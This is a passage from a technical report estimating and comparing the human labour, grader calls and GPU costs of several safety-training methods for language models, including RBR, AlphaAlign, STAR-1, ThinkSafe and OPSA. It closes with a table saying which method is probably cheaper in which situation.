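| Judgements | 27,000 ratings from 1 to 7 | 7,588 yes-or-no answers |
| Time for each (assumed) | 2 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Total time | 900 hours | 32 hours |
| Hourly pay (assumed) | $30 | $100 |
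| Cost | $27,000 | $3,200 |

Both totals are probably too low. They don't include the annotators' work supplying an ideal response to every prompt and resampling responses that were too alike. They also leave out the weekly audits of the annotators' work and the rewriting of RBR's grader prompts.

Collecting fewer human ratings doesn't work as well. Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 responses and trained a medium-sized model on it, which had an F1 score of 81.5, compared with 85.7 for the full human data and 94.1 for RBR. The comparison with RBR is only approximate, because annotators rated the human data, while the researchers labelled the 518 responses for RBR.

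Testing also takes human work, whichever method the developer uses. The team labelled 1,338 test prompts by hand and judged 1,059 responses in its blind comparison of three models. Both numbers are more than twice the 518 responses labelled for RBR's training. If a model writes and filters the training examples, evaluation may be the largest remaining human task.

### Grader calls

This estimate assumes that the grader needs a separate call for each proposition and that each prompt appears once in training, as it did in the main RBR experiments. It also assumes eight rollouts per prompt, a number taken from AlphaAlign.

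| Response type | Training prompts | Calls per response | One response per prompt | Eight responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 2,537 | 15 | 38,055 | 304,440 |
| Soft refusal | 479 | 18 | 8,622 | 68,976 |
| Comply | 2,855 | 13 | 37,115 | 296,920 |
| Total | 5,871 | – | 83,792 | 670,336 |

Assuming each call reads 1,000 tokens, grading costs about $84 for one response per prompt and $670 for eight. The larger figure is about 2.5% of the $27,000 for human ratings.

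The grader also runs before and after RL. The team fitted the reward's weights on four synthetic responses to each prompt, and running every proposition on these would take another 335,000 calls. About 300 prompts per response type are enough for the fit, so a developer could reduce this to 55,200 calls. However, the ideal responses in that set also serve as SFT examples, so a smaller set would provide fewer examples for SFT. Testing five checkpoints on the 1,338 test prompts could take another 97,000 calls.

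A phrase list eliminates all grader calls during training, because an ordinary processor can search a response for 20 phrases almost instantly. But at the assumed prices this saves at most $670, which is a poor reason to accept a verifier that can misclassify an apology followed by harmful instructions as a refusal. With eight rollouts per prompt, a guard model that judges safety and refusal in one call would need about 47,000 calls, a fourteenth as many as evaluating the propositions would.

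The saving matters more in longer runs. With 40,000 prompts and eight rollouts each, every pass through the data would take RBR about 4.6 million calls and cost $4,600. Waiting for the grader may also slow each update.

### Rollouts

Zhang and colleagues trained on about 6,450 prompts, including XSTest, using four A100 GPUs, a batch size of 16 and eight rollouts per prompt. They report substantial improvement in fewer than 200 steps.

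If the batch size counts prompts, 200 steps produce

200 × 16 × 8 = 25,600 responses.

If it counts responses instead, the total is only 3,200 responses. The rest of this estimate assumes that it counts prompts, so the 200 steps would cover 3,200 prompts, about half of the training set. The team scheduled two full passes, which would take about 800 steps and produce 103,000 responses. Stopping after 200 steps would therefore save about three-quarters of the sampling.

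A developer has to test the model during training to know when to stop. The team tested it every ten steps, or 20 times in 200 steps. Assuming 500 prompts per test, this adds 10,000 responses, or about 40% more sampling.

Sequences could have at most 2,048 tokens, so 25,600 responses contain at most about 52 million tokens. The published settings don't include a running time, so the cost of using the four GPUs is unknown.

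### Producing and training on written examples

STAR-1 and ThinkSafe divide their costs very differently. The ThinkSafe training time is for Qwen3-0.6B, and the STAR-1 time is for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 40,961 | About 40,000 |
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | The student itself |
| Filter | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
| Responses that passed | 5.8% | 95% for harmful prompts, 99% for benign ones |
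| Examples used | 1,000 | Nearly all that passed |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 3 |
| Hardware | 8 A5000 GPUs | 2 H100 GPUs |
| Training time | 45 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Time to write the data | Not included | 0.45 hours |

Almost all of STAR-1's cost comes from making the dataset. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 41 responses for every one that Wang and colleagues kept. If GPT-4o needed one call to classify each prompt and another to score each response, the dataset took about 123,000 calls to large models. A developer who downloads the finished dataset avoids this cost and can train an 8-billion-parameter model in six GPU-hours, but has to accept the team's eight policies.

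ThinkSafe needs no teacher model, and its filter rejects few responses. It rejects more from weaker models, including 13% of the smallest DeepSeek-distilled model's responses to harmful prompts. The choice of filter doesn't seem to matter much, since replacing Llama Guard with WildGuard raised Qwen3-8B's average error rate only from 4.5% to 5.1%.

*ThinkSafe* also compares its running time with that of two methods that sample responses throughout training. All runs used Qwen3-0.6B and two H100 GPUs. ThinkSafe's times include generating the training data.

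| Training | Hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 6.1 | $18 |
| ThinkSafe with a drift penalty on benign prompts | 3.45 | 6.9 | $21 |
| GRPO, eight rollouts per prompt | 21.3 | 42.6 | $128 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 74.4 | $223 |

GRPO took seven times as long as ThinkSafe and produced a less safe model. Generating eight responses to every prompt at ThinkSafe's speed would take 3.6 hours per pass, and the model would then have to train on eight times as many responses.

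The gap may be due as much to the length of the GRPO run as to the method. AlphaAlign's 25,600 responses are 8% of the 320,000 that eight rollouts for each of 40,000 prompts would produce. If a run that short were enough to make this model safe, RL might cost no more than ThinkSafe.

The cost difference starts to matter for larger models. If computation grows in proportion to model size, training an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $240 with ThinkSafe and $1,700 with GRPO. Both figures may be too low, because larger models in the same family generated longer responses. Even so, computation at this scale costs much less than 27,000 human ratings.

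### Cheaper examples and fewer prompts

SafePath, which ThinkSafe tested as a baseline, needs no written reasoning from a teacher. It trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning untrained. With the usual 400 examples, Qwen3-8B's average error rate was 20.7%, slightly above the 19.6% before training. With ThinkSafe's full set of prompts, the rate fell to 11.5%, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. The developer therefore still needs a large set of prompts.

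Harmful prompts can also be a bottleneck. Fu and colleagues point out that carefully collected sets contain only hundreds or thousands of them, while harmless prompts are plentiful. Their method, OPSA, trains on prompts labelled harmful or benign, without written responses or a grader. To compare safety instructions for the teacher, they trained models on 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. The middle column below gives the average scores for the instruction they also used in the full runs.

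| Model | Safety score before training | With 96 harmful prompts | With all 40,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 88.4 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 55.8 | 73.0 | 78.1 |

The small sets gave roughly four-fifths of the full improvement. The middle column slightly overstates the results, because the team picked the best checkpoint from each small run by its score on the same tests. OPSA also did better than ThinkSafe when both had a tenth of the data. In a separate test on two small models, with 8 to 128 harmful prompts, OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe in 46 of 48 comparisons.

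Using fewer prompts should also reduce the compute OPSA needs. The full runs used two A100 GPUs for models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and four for the 8-billion-parameter models. On-policy self-distillation was the slowest method in ThinkSafe's timings, so a developer with few GPUs has good reason to try a small set of prompts first.

### Changing the policy

Suppose a company decides that when its chatbot refuses to write malware, it should add a sentence explaining why. RBR's current rules treat anything beyond a brief refusal as a fault, so the company would have to:

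1. Replace that rule with a new proposition, such as "gives a one-sentence reason".
2. Write a grader prompt for it and check the prompt against hand-labelled responses. The existing set has 132 responses to hard-refusal prompts, but the company may need new ones that contain explanations.
3. Generate new ideal and flawed responses and refit the weights, which takes minutes once the responses exist.
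4. Run RL again.

With SFT, the company would change the teacher's instructions, regenerate the refusals, filter them and retrain. It could leave the answers to harmless prompts alone. The amount of work depends largely on how strict the filter is. If only 5.8% of new responses got full marks, as in STAR-1, 1,000 good examples would take about 17,000 attempts. Reusing prompts that had already produced a perfect response would probably take fewer.

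Mu and colleagues base their claim that RBR is easy to update on a comparison with human ratings. When a teacher model writes the SFT examples instead, changing its instructions is about as easy as changing a rule. The main difference is then what has to run afterwards, and SFT was much quicker in the one timed comparison.

The teacher must still be able to follow the new instructions. With Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* found that a plain order to refuse worked better than asking the model to assess the risks or examine the user's intent. A small model that writes its own examples may therefore be unable to carry out a detailed policy, in which case the company would need a stronger teacher.

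With AlphaAlign, the company would only need to relabel prompts about picking locks as benign and rerun RL to allow them. Rewarding compliance with the new sentence about malware would require a new verifier, because the phrase list can't detect whether a refusal explains itself.

Zhang and colleagues argue that pipelines based on handwritten policies depend too heavily on them, and suggest that models trained with deliberative alignment may behave inconsistently after a policy changes. This is a reasonable concern, but AlphaAlign also has a policy. Because that policy is implicit in the prompt labels and in what the model already classifies as harmful, nobody can edit it in one place.

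A company can also keep its old human ratings and add rules to correct them. In Mu and colleagues' experiment with outdated safety data, adding rules raised the share of hard refusals in the ideal style from 0% to 75%.

### Which approach is cheaper

These are judgements based on the figures above, and a developer with different prices or a much larger model could reach different ones.

| Situation | Probably cheaper | Reason |
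|---|---|---|
| No strong teacher, but the model refuses when told to | SFT on the model's own responses | The model can write the examples, and a free guard model can filter them |
| No strong teacher, and the model has had no safety training | RL with prompt labels | The model may write few usable examples, though RL still needs some safe rollouts |
| Frequent policy changes, with RL before every release anyway | RBR | The extra cost is mainly the safety prompts and their grader calls |
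| Frequent policy changes, with no regular RL runs | SFT on examples written by a model | Regenerating the examples and retraining is quicker than a long RL run |
| Small budget | SFT on a published dataset | STAR-1 needs six GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Few harmful prompts | OPSA | It gave most of its benefit with 96 harmful prompts |
| Existing RL system and a capable grader | RBR | The company already pays for rollouts and a helpfulness reward model |
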